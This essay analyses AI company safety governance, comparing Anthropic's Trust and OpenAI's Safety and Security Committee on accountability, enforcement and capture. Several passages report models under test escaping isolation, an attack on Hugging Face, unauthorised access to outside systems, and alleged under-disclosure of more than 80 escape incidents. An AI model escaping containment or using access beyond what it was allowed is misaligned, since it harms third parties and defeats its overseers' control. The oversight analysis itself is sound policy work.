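Two months is enough time for several committee meetings, and determined trustees of such a company could even replace a director. But knowledge was missing, even among OpenAI's own staff. The choice between the powers hardly matters when the people closest to the models don't understand what they are seeing. If we set *e* at 0.2 to reflect this, a body that has chosen good directors gets only 0.18 of the best possible outcome in Aghion and Tirole's formula. A body with a veto over everything, including evaluations, gets about 0.21 if it is informed one time in ten.

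OpenAI's Committee formally has powers beyond a release veto. The agreements make it responsible for safety and security practices in "model development and deployment," so it could perhaps have ordered OpenAI to stop the evaluation or strengthen the isolation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the Committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI has since said that the Committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

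Appointment power covers more here than a veto limited to releases, but it did not prevent such incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after staff accidentally left the models in an environment without proper isolation, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case more serious. Directors with the right priorities can ask every quarter whether the test environments are secure, but if managers mistakenly believe they are, the directors will get a reassuring answer and move on.

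A reporting rule would help overseers with either power. A company could promise to tell them within, say, 72 hours whenever a model gets around its restrictions, in testing or in use, even if staff think the event is minor. Under such a rule, the Committee at OpenAI could have received a first report in May and another in late June. Kolter or somebody else with the right background might then have recognised a pattern in what busy engineers had treated as separate faults.

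Outside experts can also notice what the company's staff miss. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently assess the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangement lets the assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and talk with employees, so they may hear about problems before anyone writes a formal report. OpenAI could make them more useful to the Committee by having them send their findings to the Committee and management at the same time. Committee members then wouldn't have to wait for a manager to decide that a finding was important enough to pass on.

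## Who answers for a bad release

Suppose an AI company's tests find that one in fifty requests for help with a cyberattack gets past a new model's safeguards. Managers judge this good enough, and the company releases the model. Within two weeks, criminals use it to shut down the computers of thirty hospitals, and several patients die. The hospitals can sue the company whether its overseers hold a veto or choose directors, but the two powers differ in who else has to explain the decision to release the model.

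### The same launch under each power

If a committee had to approve the launch, investigators can start with its records. They might learn that staff sent the members the test results on 19 April and that the members met on 28 April and voted four to one to approve. They can then ask each of the four why they accepted one failure in fifty. If the page on cyberattacks never reached the committee, they can ask the manager who left it out.

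If the committee could only halt launches, much less may be on record, because a member who did nothing cast no vote. She may have had doubts but expected her colleagues to disagree, or been waiting for more data when the launch went ahead. Investigators still know who she is and, from the launch date, when she should have acted.

If trustees only choose directors, they can say after a bad release that they elected an experienced executive eighteen months earlier and had no reason to expect carelessness. The directors can say that they heard a summary of the tests, asked sensible questions and relied on the managers' judgment. If nobody called a vote, no director approved the launch. All of them may be telling the truth. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to find one who is responsible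 for it.

Anthropic's structure reduces the problem somewhat. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, and people would probably question them first. But the committee apparently only examines and advises, so they could say that others made the decision.

Defenders of appointment power can reply that directors answer to the trustees for everything they do. A director who supported the May launch may also have opposed spending on security in January and accepted late test reports all year. Each act alone may not justify dismissal, but the trustees can act on the pattern without proving that the launch was negligent. A body that judges one model at a time may never see such a pattern, and could not dismiss the director if it did.

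This makes the directors more accountable than a veto would, but the trustees answer mainly to one another. If the trustees kept the director, the hospitals could do nothing about it.

### Approval as an excuse for managers

A veto can also make managers less careful, because they can share the blame with whoever approved the launch. Suppose the chief executive gains one unit from launching a model now instead of repairing it first, and would personally lose 20 units if it did serious harm. He launches only if the risk is below 5%. If a committee has to approve launches, and its approval would spare him half the blame, he would lose only 10 units, so he submits any model with a risk below 10%. If the committee fails to block half of the models with risks between 5% and 10%, the public will get some models that he would have held back on his own.

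In the earlier example of the doubtful safeguard, the effect was the opposite, because managers who feared a halt repaired the model first. Both effects can occur at once. A strict committee will probably make managers more careful, but having a lenient one may be worse than having no committee.

A company can limit the damage by having the chief executive certify the evidence in writing before the committee sees it, so that the committee's approval adds to his responsibility instead of replacing it. Anthropic does something similar with its Risk Reports, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must judge adequate before the board and the Trust receive them.

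Managers without a veto body above them can still say they told the board, but a general briefing is a weaker excuse than a signed approval from such a body.

### What stockholders can enforce

Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance the interests they must consider. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing made such a suit much easier to bring. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, about 20,600 shares are enough, whereas 2% of the company would cost tens of billions of dollars. The hospitals in the example could not sue on this ground unless they owned enough stock.

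Winning would be harder, because a court will uphold the directors' decision if they informed themselves, had no personal interest in the outcome, and chose something that a person of sound judgment could have approved. Directors who discussed the one-in-fifty failure rate and launched anyway would probably win, though they would be more likely to lose if they had never asked for the test results.

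Stockholders can also sue directors who in bad faith fail to oversee a company's most important risks. In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery let Boeing's stockholders pursue such a claim after two crashes of the 737 Max killed 346 people. Before the crashes, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million. Because the stockholders had sued on the company's behalf, the directors' insurers paid that money to Boeing, and the victims' families got none of it. Anthropic's board has a safety committee, so its stockholders would probably have to show that directors ignored clear warnings.

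The trustees are harder to hold accountable. Only Anthropic and large, long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. They would have to argue that the trustees broke their duties by electing or keeping the wrong directors, which is difficult if those directors had good records. They also may not want to sue, since investors have more reason to challenge trustees who hold back a profitable model than trustees who allow a dangerous one to be released, unless the release later costs the company a lot of money.

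OpenAI is still private, so its stockholders need the full 2% to sue. That is about $25 billion of stock at the $1.25 trillion valuation given in iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал, но продолжает терять по $11* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company, so it could easily meet the requirement. But it would be suing directors it had appointed, most of whom also sit on its own board.

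### What the attorneys general can enforce

OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity, so state attorneys general supervise it. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Only the nonprofit signed for OpenAI, so if the for-profit company ignored the Committee, the state's most direct claim under the agreement would probably be against the nonprofit for allowing it.

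For a single bad launch, the attorneys general may find their general authority over charities more useful. It lets them make sure that the Foundation's directors carry out their duties to the mission. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), they could in principle intervene if the Committee failed, for commercial reasons, to halt a dangerous model, or if the Foundation kept for-profit directors who undermined the mission. A public official could thus challenge the Foundation over either of its powers. Nobody outside Anthropic and its investors is known to have a similar right over the Trust.

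In the hospital example, the state would have to show why the Committee approved the launch, and an honest mistake would probably not be enough. State officials would have some information from regular meetings, since senior people from the for-profit company must be available to meet them every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. But OpenAI does not have to notify the state before a launch. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a change of control, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review them. An official who heard in April that a model's safeguards were weak could ask questions, but could not use this clause to have the Foundation pay for an expert review.

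Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, told Fortune (2026) that neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, so it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it. The agreements partly address this problem by requiring directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety matters. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could argue that an early launch does that. Anthropic's stated purpose at least includes developing AI responsibly, though only its stockholders can sue over how directors weigh it.

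### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company. The attack came from models under test rather than released ones, but the case shows whom a state holds responsible when a model does harm. The Foundation, whose Committee can halt releases, may have to defend itself in court alongside the company that builds the models.

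The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to them together as OpenAI and does not separate their roles. In a statement in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the Attorney General blamed an internal culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. That accusation is against the whole organisation and does not specify what any director or Committee member should have done.

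Bonta sued under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares. Neither law depends on the 2025 agreement or on a company having a nonprofit parent. California could therefore bring similar claims against Anthropic, whatever powers its trustees hold.

California is seeking court orders to end OpenAI's alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state's investigators that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, but had told the public about only 27. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties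 would total $400,000. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, or about $400,000 every five minutes. A court might instead count violations by, for instance, the number of people misled, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably still matter more than the penalties.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the state. But Bonta's office alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages,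 according to a CyberScoop report cited in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has yet tested these allegations. If state investigators with subpoenas have trouble getting details, though, outsiders have little chance of reconstructing what the Committee knew before a launch.

### What each company makes public

The table compares what outsiders can read about each body.

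| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that create its power | The charter is public; the trust agreement and a related voting agreement were not as of 7 October 2026 | The agreement with California is public; the contract behind the approval right is not |
| Uses of its power | Anthropic announces the directors the Trust elects | OpenAI publishes no regular record; Kolter testified about some delays |
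| Regular reports by the company | Securities filings, Risk Reports and an annual Public Benefit Report | An annual mission report, the first due about late October 2026 |

It is easier to see how the Trust has used its main power, choosing directors, because appointments are public. But a list of directors does not show how they handled a launch, and securities filings probably wouldn't either. A listed company has to tell investors how often its board met, for example, but not how each director voted.

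Anthropic's stockholders can also inspect board minutes under Delaware law if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected failures of oversight. After the hospital attack, they could learn from the minutes whether the directors had discussed the one-in-fifty failure rate. They can sue if Anthropic misled them in its filings. Anthropic would have difficulty defending itself if it had claimed that its board reviewed every major launch and the minutes showed otherwise.

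At OpenAI, the unpublished contract could decide who was responsible. If the May launch fell outside the Committee's approval right, the members could truthfully say that it hadn't needed their approval. They could still have halted it, but they could argue that they had no duty to review it. The nonprofit's board set out the Committee's authority in a resolution of 15 September 2024, which is also unpublished. California's attorney general must receive the contract, so at least one outsider can check its terms.

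Selling shares to the public might make the contract public, because US rules require a company to file its important contracts with its prospectus. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June OpenAI had filed confidentially for such a sale. iXBT later reported that the company had postponed it until 2027.

Public benefit corporations must also report on their stated purpose, but the law requires little. Ebrahim's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, in The Conversation, describes the requirement as an annual report to stockholders and the public, with the board deciding what goes in it. Delaware's statute requires only a statement to stockholders at least every two years, and does not itself require the company to publish it. Anthropic's annual public report therefore goes beyond the statute, and OpenAI must issue one because of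 its agreements with the attorneys general.

### The September 2026 review

Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record against those agreements in September 2026. The review's five signatories work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and for Encode AI. They campaign for nonprofit control of OpenAI and call the reorganisation "a major loss for the public," so they had reason to look for failures. Of 20 commitments, they graded five as compliant, eight as presumed compliant, one as partially compliant and three as potentially noncompliant, and left three undecided.

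The table gives the grades that bear most directly on releases.

| Commitment | Grade | Basis for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation can appoint and remove the for-profit's directors | Compliant | It still holds the Class N stock |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety matters | Potentially noncompliant | The charter contains the rule, but several incidents cast doubt on how directors apply it |
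| The Committee has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has revealed nothing about the contract |
| The Committee's chair stays off the for-profit board but can observe its meetings | Presumed compliant | Kolter is still chair and presumably has this access |
| The Committee can halt a release | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delays |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No public sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
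| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Undecided | The deadline had not passed, and OpenAI had named nobody |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | Undecided | OpenAI had not yet published a report |

These grades are more lenient than one might expect from campaigners. "Presumed compliant" means only that the reviewers found no evidence of a breach, and for the approval right they had no evidence of compliance either. They graded the power to halt releases as compliant because the Committee had requested delays. Those requests are good evidence that the Committee takes part in decisions, but weaker evidence that it could stop a launch the company badly wanted.

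Their doubts about the mission-only rule rely largely on the Hugging Face incident, but a serious accident does not show what the directors considered beforehand. The directors might have ignored profit, as the rule requires, and still misjudged the danger. Minutes of their meetings would be better evidence, but OpenAI hasn't released any.

Christiano's appointment on 9 September has since changed the entry on the second director. The *OpenAI Report Card*, campaigners' assessment of the first year under the agreements, accepts that he meets the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. By its count, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

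The September reviewers also compared two sets of OpenAI's own safety rules. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law, and it can face penalties in California for breaking it. The older Preparedness Framework, which was not written to satisfy those laws, is stricter. For example, OpenAI promised in it to work with outsiders on evaluations, but wrote in the new framework only that it "may" seek their input. The reviewers found that the older document also covers models used inside the company, while the new one is mostly about models deployed externally. They added that OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework to mention the Committee's power to require safety measures, so an employee who consulted it before a launch would not learn that the Committee could still stop the release.

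### OpenAI's first mission report

The for-profit company has to publish reports "at least annually" showing progress toward its mission. The agreement with California sets no date, but OpenAI completed its reorganisation on 28 October 2025, so the first report was due about a year later. OpenAI is not known to have published it by the end of November 2026. If it has missed the deadline, the attorney general could take the matter to the San Francisco court, though OpenAI could cite the lack of a fixed date in its defence.

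There is therefore still no known official account of how often the Committee has used its veto. Even if the report had come out on time, it might not have included one, because the clause does not mention the Committee. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when and how the Committee had delayed or halted models, what part it played in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack, and how staff told it about earlier incidents. The reviewers also wanted OpenAI to confirm that the Committee's contractual rights would remain in force after a sale of shares to the public.

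OpenAI could answer the first question in a few lines for each major launch. It could state when the Committee received the test results, when it made its decision, any conditions it set, and how many members agreed. None of this would help an attacker or reveal much to a competitor. OpenAI could withhold the technical reasons for a delay until it had fixed the problem, and readers could still see from the dates how long the Committee had to study the model.

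## Which power is harder to capture, and whether either holds without outside enforcement

An oversight body can publish every decision it makes and still decide whatever suits the company.

Capture takes effect faster with a veto, because a captured committee can approve the next launch. If a company captured its trustees, the directors elected by earlier trustees would keep their seats until somebody replaced them, so the board might resist for a while. But with appointment power, the company can also leave the trustees alone and win over the directors, who see far more of the chief executive than the trustees do.

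### Who picks the overseers

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after what Anthropic described as a year-long search. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. Sitting trustees are supposed to have elected the other three now in office, so the company no longer picks its overseers directly. It may still influence the choice, since the trustees must consider the chief executive's views on candidates, and people often choose successors who resemble themselves. Each trustee also needs the others' votes again within a year, which could discourage trustees from disagreeing with the rest.

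Morley and colleagues compare this method to how a nonprofit hospital's directors elect their successors. But a hospital also needs a licence to treat patients, whereas no American AI company needs one to launch a model.

At OpenAI, the main concern is that the Foundation's board, which can remove the for-profit's directors, largely overlaps with the for-profit's board. By the campaigners' count, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both, enough to outvote the other two. OpenAI can reply that these directors know the business well, and that managers can't tell the two boards different stories. But sitting on both boards doesn't make directors more willing to vote for their own removal. Anthropic's trustees don't face this conflict because they have no seats on its board.

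In Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried argues that OpenAI's directors are hardly more constrained than they were in 2023, and that Altman selected the current board. That is too strong for at least two of the directors, since Adam D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman and Christiano has publicly criticised how OpenAI is handling the risk of losing control of AI.

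Research on ordinary companies supports the worry about selection. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen measured what share of a company's directors had joined after its chief executive took office. Among listed US companies, boards with a larger share of such directors paid the chief executive more and were less likely to dismiss them for poor performance. Among directors who had joined under the current chief executive, those who counted as independent under the usual definition did not monitor any better than those who didn't.

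Anthropic and OpenAI both do badly on this measure. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding, so every other director joined under him. D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board the year before Altman became chief executive, but nearly all the other directors joined later. The study does show that calling a director "independent" means little until we know who chose them, but its measure is only a proxy for the chief executive's influence over appointments. The measure can't distinguish a director the Trust elected from one Amodei picked, and the study looked at dismissals, pay and investment, not safety.

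### Money, jobs and outside ties

The Trust has no financial stake in a launch, but the OpenAI Foundation's quarter of OpenAI is worth around $310 billion. If a delayed launch reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would have about $3 billion less to give away. Committee members don't own this money, but they help run a charity whose grants depend on it. A conscientious director could see a profitable launch as a way to fund medical research. OpenAI requires directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions, but this does not clearly rule out such reasoning, because the grants serve the mission too.

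Anthropic's trustees may have a weaker tie of the same kind. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the seven founders have pledged 80% of their personal equity in the company to charitable causes. Based on the shareholdings Financial Express lists, the pledge was worth roughly $113 billion at the offer price. Trustees have come from charities, a think tank and a university, and institutions like these rely partly on gifts. No gift to a trustee's employer is known to have influenced the Trust, but the founders could remove the doubt by promising to make no such gifts while the trustee serves.

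The prospect of a job at the company can also make an overseer dependent. Cuéllar left the Trust to join Anthropic a few months after his appointment. There is no evidence that he favored the company as a trustee, but his successors now know that it hires trustees. Anthropic could require them to wait two years before taking a job there. However, strict rules can deprive the Trust of expertise. Matheny, one of its AI safety experts, resigned in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with his research institute's policy work.

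Committee members have outside interests too. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe app offers chatbots built on models from OpenAI and its rivals, so holding back a model may delay a feature in his own product. The effect on Quora is probably small, but the Committee has so few members that even one recusal matters.

### How stockholders can change the Trust

Anthropic's failsafe amendments let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls this a "kill switch".

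Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on his site AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless because of the failsafe. Stockholders might never have to use it, he pointed out, because trustees who feared losing their powers would avoid upsetting stockholders. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or said how large the supermajorities had to be. He reasoned that the company must have known these details mattered, and he took its silence as a sign that they would look bad.

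Fried expects the failsafe to have the same effect but approves of it. He told Gioino that if investors strongly dislike what the trustees are planning, "I expect the guardians will back off," which he thinks prevents reckless decisions that would harm investors. Stein-Perlman thinks backing off could defeat the purpose of the Trust, since the trustees are most useful when investors want something dangerous.

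A few weeks after his first post, Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware. Under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, stockholders could until November 2025 meet the threshold with 75% of the general voting power, excluding the Trust's own, and have needed 85% since. They could also meet it through separate votes by class, which since November 2025 have required 75% of the founders' voting common stock, half of the earliest investors' preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock.

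The charter also required the consent of 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that means six votes, so at least three of the four directors chosen by the Trust would have to agree to weaken it. This protects the Trust well as long as the trustees choose directors who value it.

Stein-Perlman saw nothing bad in the charter, which he called a small reason for optimism, and later said he tentatively found the thresholds reasonable. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, had told Time that Amazon and Google could not help form a supermajority because they owned no voting shares. Stein-Perlman had also worried about the stockholders' right to enforce the trust agreement, but someone outside Anthropic told him that this right was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules.

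His objection to the secrecy still stands. The requirement for board consent protects the charter, but perhaps not the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in October 2026. If stockholders can amend that agreement on their own, they might limit what trustees may do with the Class T stock without changing the stock.

### Founder LLC and the failsafe

Anthropic's share sale changed who has the votes. The founders' 50.1% of the general votes comes from a single Class F share, held through a company called Founder LLC. Each founder still at Anthropic gets one vote on how to vote the share, so four of the seven can direct it. A founder who quits, dies, sells too many shares or is guilty of serious misconduct can lose membership in Founder LLC, and the Class F share starts to expire when two or fewer founders or successors remain.

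Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the interests of the Trust and Founder LLC may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The founders' 50.1% of voting rights does not shrink when the company issues new shares.

It is unclear whether these votes count towards a failsafe amendment. Financial Express says they apply to "general shareholder matters", which may or may not include changes to the Trust. The 2024 charter counted all stock entitled to vote generally except the Trust's, and the Class F share seems to fit that description. But Anthropic wrote that charter before Founder LLC existed. All five of Anthropic's current share classes are common stock, so the old rules for votes by preferred stockholders can't work as written, and Anthropic may have changed the thresholds too.

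The table gives the share of Class A votes that an amendment would need under three possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Founder LLC's votes count, and it votes in favour | Only Class A votes count |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% of Class A votes | 67% of Class A votes |
| 75% | 50% of Class A votes | 75% of Class A votes |
| 85% | 70% of Class A votes | 85% of Class A votes |

If Founder LLC's votes count, no amendment can pass without the founders, because everyone else has only 49.9%. The Trust would then be safer from investors but more exposed to the founders, who could change it if enough other stockholders voted with them.

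If only Class A votes count, the founders could probably use their personal shares to block an amendment that needs 85% approval, but not one with a lower threshold. They appear to hold between 15% and 17% of the Class A votes after excluding Amazon's shares and others without votes, though some of the shares attributed to them are options and other awards. The total share count and Amazon's non-voting stake of 14.6% come from the consumer finance site Financer, which cites the final prospectus.

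Fried and Reiter's paper, written before Anthropic disclosed this structure, describes investors who can dismiss the trustees if the costs become too high. If the threshold is still 85%, investors probably can't do that unless some founders agree. The trustees would then have less to fear from Wall Street than the paper suggests, but more reason to stay on good terms with the founders, two of whom run the company.

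The Trust's power also makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that a single person or group has more than half of the votes for directors. That status lets Daniela Amodei, an executive, sit on the nominating committee, which helps her influence how the Trust uses its power. Anthropic keeps its audit and compensation committees fully independent.

The Class T stock could also end. Stein-Perlman read the 2024 charter as letting it last until the trustees decided to convert it. According to the Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic has planned for its end to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", but the report doesn't explain who would then elect the Trust's four directors. If those seats went to the general vote while Founder LLC still had its 50.1%, the founders could choose all seven directors.

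### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

The clearest case of pressure defeating a formal power happened at OpenAI. In November 2023, its nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were executives. The others were the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and D'Angelo. The board could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, and investors had no say.

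On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as board chair. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, found out only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

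Investors spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Talks over his return failed on Sunday, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video platform Twitch. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, and to give their colleagues jobs too.

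By Monday evening, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

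OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. They lost without a court challenge because they depended on employees who could leave together. Microsoft had money, computers and rights to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there, which might have left the directors in control of a company with hardly any employees.

The dispute may not have been about safety. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because of the company's safety mission. But a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed them to a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development, according to the company's summary. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. We can therefore learn more from this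 case about dismissing a popular chief executive than about holding back a dangerous model.

Fried told Gioino that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed while they and several leading safety researchers left. They did leave, but nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had never acted. Six months later, OpenAI also set up the group that became the Safety and Security Committee, perhaps partly because of the scrutiny that followed the board's action.

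A veto would probably have caused less of a revolt. Employees who disagree with a two-month delay still have their jobs, their chief executive and most of the value of their shares. Kolter's testimony that nobody pushed back against the Committee is consistent with this. But if the Committee held back OpenAI's best model for a year while rivals overtook it, employees might well threaten to leave again.

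Anthropic has the same weakness. Its seven founders left OpenAI together and have stayed together since, so directors who dismissed Dario Amodei would risk losing all of them. The founders would also still have most of the general votes.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Fried and Reiter know of only one earlier company in which self-appointed guardians could override investors for the sake of a mission that conflicted sharply with profit. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who would elect their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and social mission, while Unilever kept control of operations and finances.

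For about two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private. Then, in July 2021, the independent directors announced over Unilever's objections that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Customers organised boycotts, and seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, including in the territories Israel controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream business into a separate company.

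Gioino estimates that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The dispute probably caused only part of that fall, since investors also reacted badly to Unilever's attempt to buy a large consumer health business in early 2022.

The case shows how an owner who controls the assets can get around a veto. If its overseers blocked a launch, an AI company might license the model to a partner outside their authority. A veto should therefore cover transfers of a model as well as the company's own launches.

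Fried and Reiter count only three companies with guardians of this kind, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, which is too few to show how often such arrangements fail. The one at Ben & Jerry's lasted two decades before it broke down publicly. Its directors also took a public position on a bitter political conflict, which was bound to anger many customers. A safety body doesn't do that when it asks for another month of tests. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, though that doesn't make the paper's account wrong.

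### Danish foundation-owned companies

Danish foundations have controlled large companies for generations, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Such a foundation has no owners. It usually holds most of the stockholder votes in a company, so it can choose the directors those votes elect without deciding which products the company sells.

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. They found better economic results where the foundation's leaders kept more distance from the company's managers. This finding favours Anthropic's separate trustees over OpenAI's overlapping boards. However, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that such companies also do well when foundation directors think of themselves as "virtual owners",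 and doubts that Anthropic's trustees will think this way if they serve one-year terms.

A foundation can replace a company's board quickly, as happened at Novo Nordisk. On 21 October 2025, the company announced that its chair and the other independent directors would leave after a disagreement with the foundation over the board's composition. Stockholders elected replacements 24 days later, on 14 November, and the foundation's own chair became chair of the company's board. There was no employee revolt like the one at OpenAI.

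But the foundation wanted a stronger business. Its grants depend on the company's profits, and Fried and Reiter exclude Novo Nordisk from their list for that reason. The Danish record shows that a body with appointment power can stay in control for a long time when it and the investors mostly want the same thing. It offers little evidence about trustees who want to give up profits for safety. The OpenAI Foundation is financially more like these Danish foundations than the Trust is.

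A government agency also oversees the Danish foundations, and a foundation's board can't rewrite the charter without official approval. The foundations' survival therefore doesn't show that an internal body can protect itself without help from the state.

### Why internal checks may fail as the money grows

Toner and McCauley came to favour outside enforcement after trying to use their power as OpenAI directors to dismiss its chief executive. In *The Economist* in May 2024, they wrote that they had once hoped OpenAI could govern itself, but now believed that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profits. They wanted governments to build effective regulation. Both had reason to defend their own conduct, but few other people have tried to dismiss the head of a leading AI company they oversaw.

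The power to appoint directors and the power to veto releases both work only if managers, staff and investors accept the result, and all of them lose money when a profitable launch is delayed. At Anthropic's offer price, a delay that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost stockholders about $11 billion. The trustees have nothing comparable to offer anyone who supports a delay.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure leads companies to abandon social commitments. For example, a bidder who plans to cut safety testing might offer a stockholder with 1,000 shares an extra $10 a share. She might refuse the $10,000 if her refusal alone would stop the plan. But her shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she sells, and thousands of others reason the same way. Directors who know this may cut the testing themselves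 before any bidder appears.

Founder LLC and the Trust largely protect Anthropic from a hostile takeover. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this solves only part of the problem, because employees and large business partners, which it calls "superstakeholders", also have a stake in future profits. It predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will both drift towards maximising profit. An employee with $5 million of Anthropic stock would lose $250,000 if a delay lowered the share price by 5%, and could take a job with a rival.

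Anthropic's partners have even more at stake. According to The Tech Portal, Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic stock at the offer price. Financer reports that Anthropic has committed to spending at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $121 billion with Google on computing capacity. Amazon can influence Anthropic without a vote because Anthropic relies on its computers. Neither partner is known to have opposed a safety measure, and both would suffer if an Anthropic model caused a disaster, so they may want more caution than the chapter assumes.

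Competition strengthens the case for outside enforcement. Fried and Reiter point out that if only one or two companies have guardians, rivals will take the profitable opportunities those companies give up. Even an incorruptible Trust can't stop another company from launching a model. A law can apply to every AI company, and employees can't overturn it by threatening to move to a competitor.

### What internal bodies can do before the law

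Defenders of internal bodies can argue that good laws often arrive late, without claiming that these bodies are better than good laws. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it wrote that AI was advancing too fast for the laws and norms that restrain other industries with large effects on the public. OpenAI's Committee has since delayed models that no American regulator had to approve. Its members can also see unfinished work that a government may never hear about.

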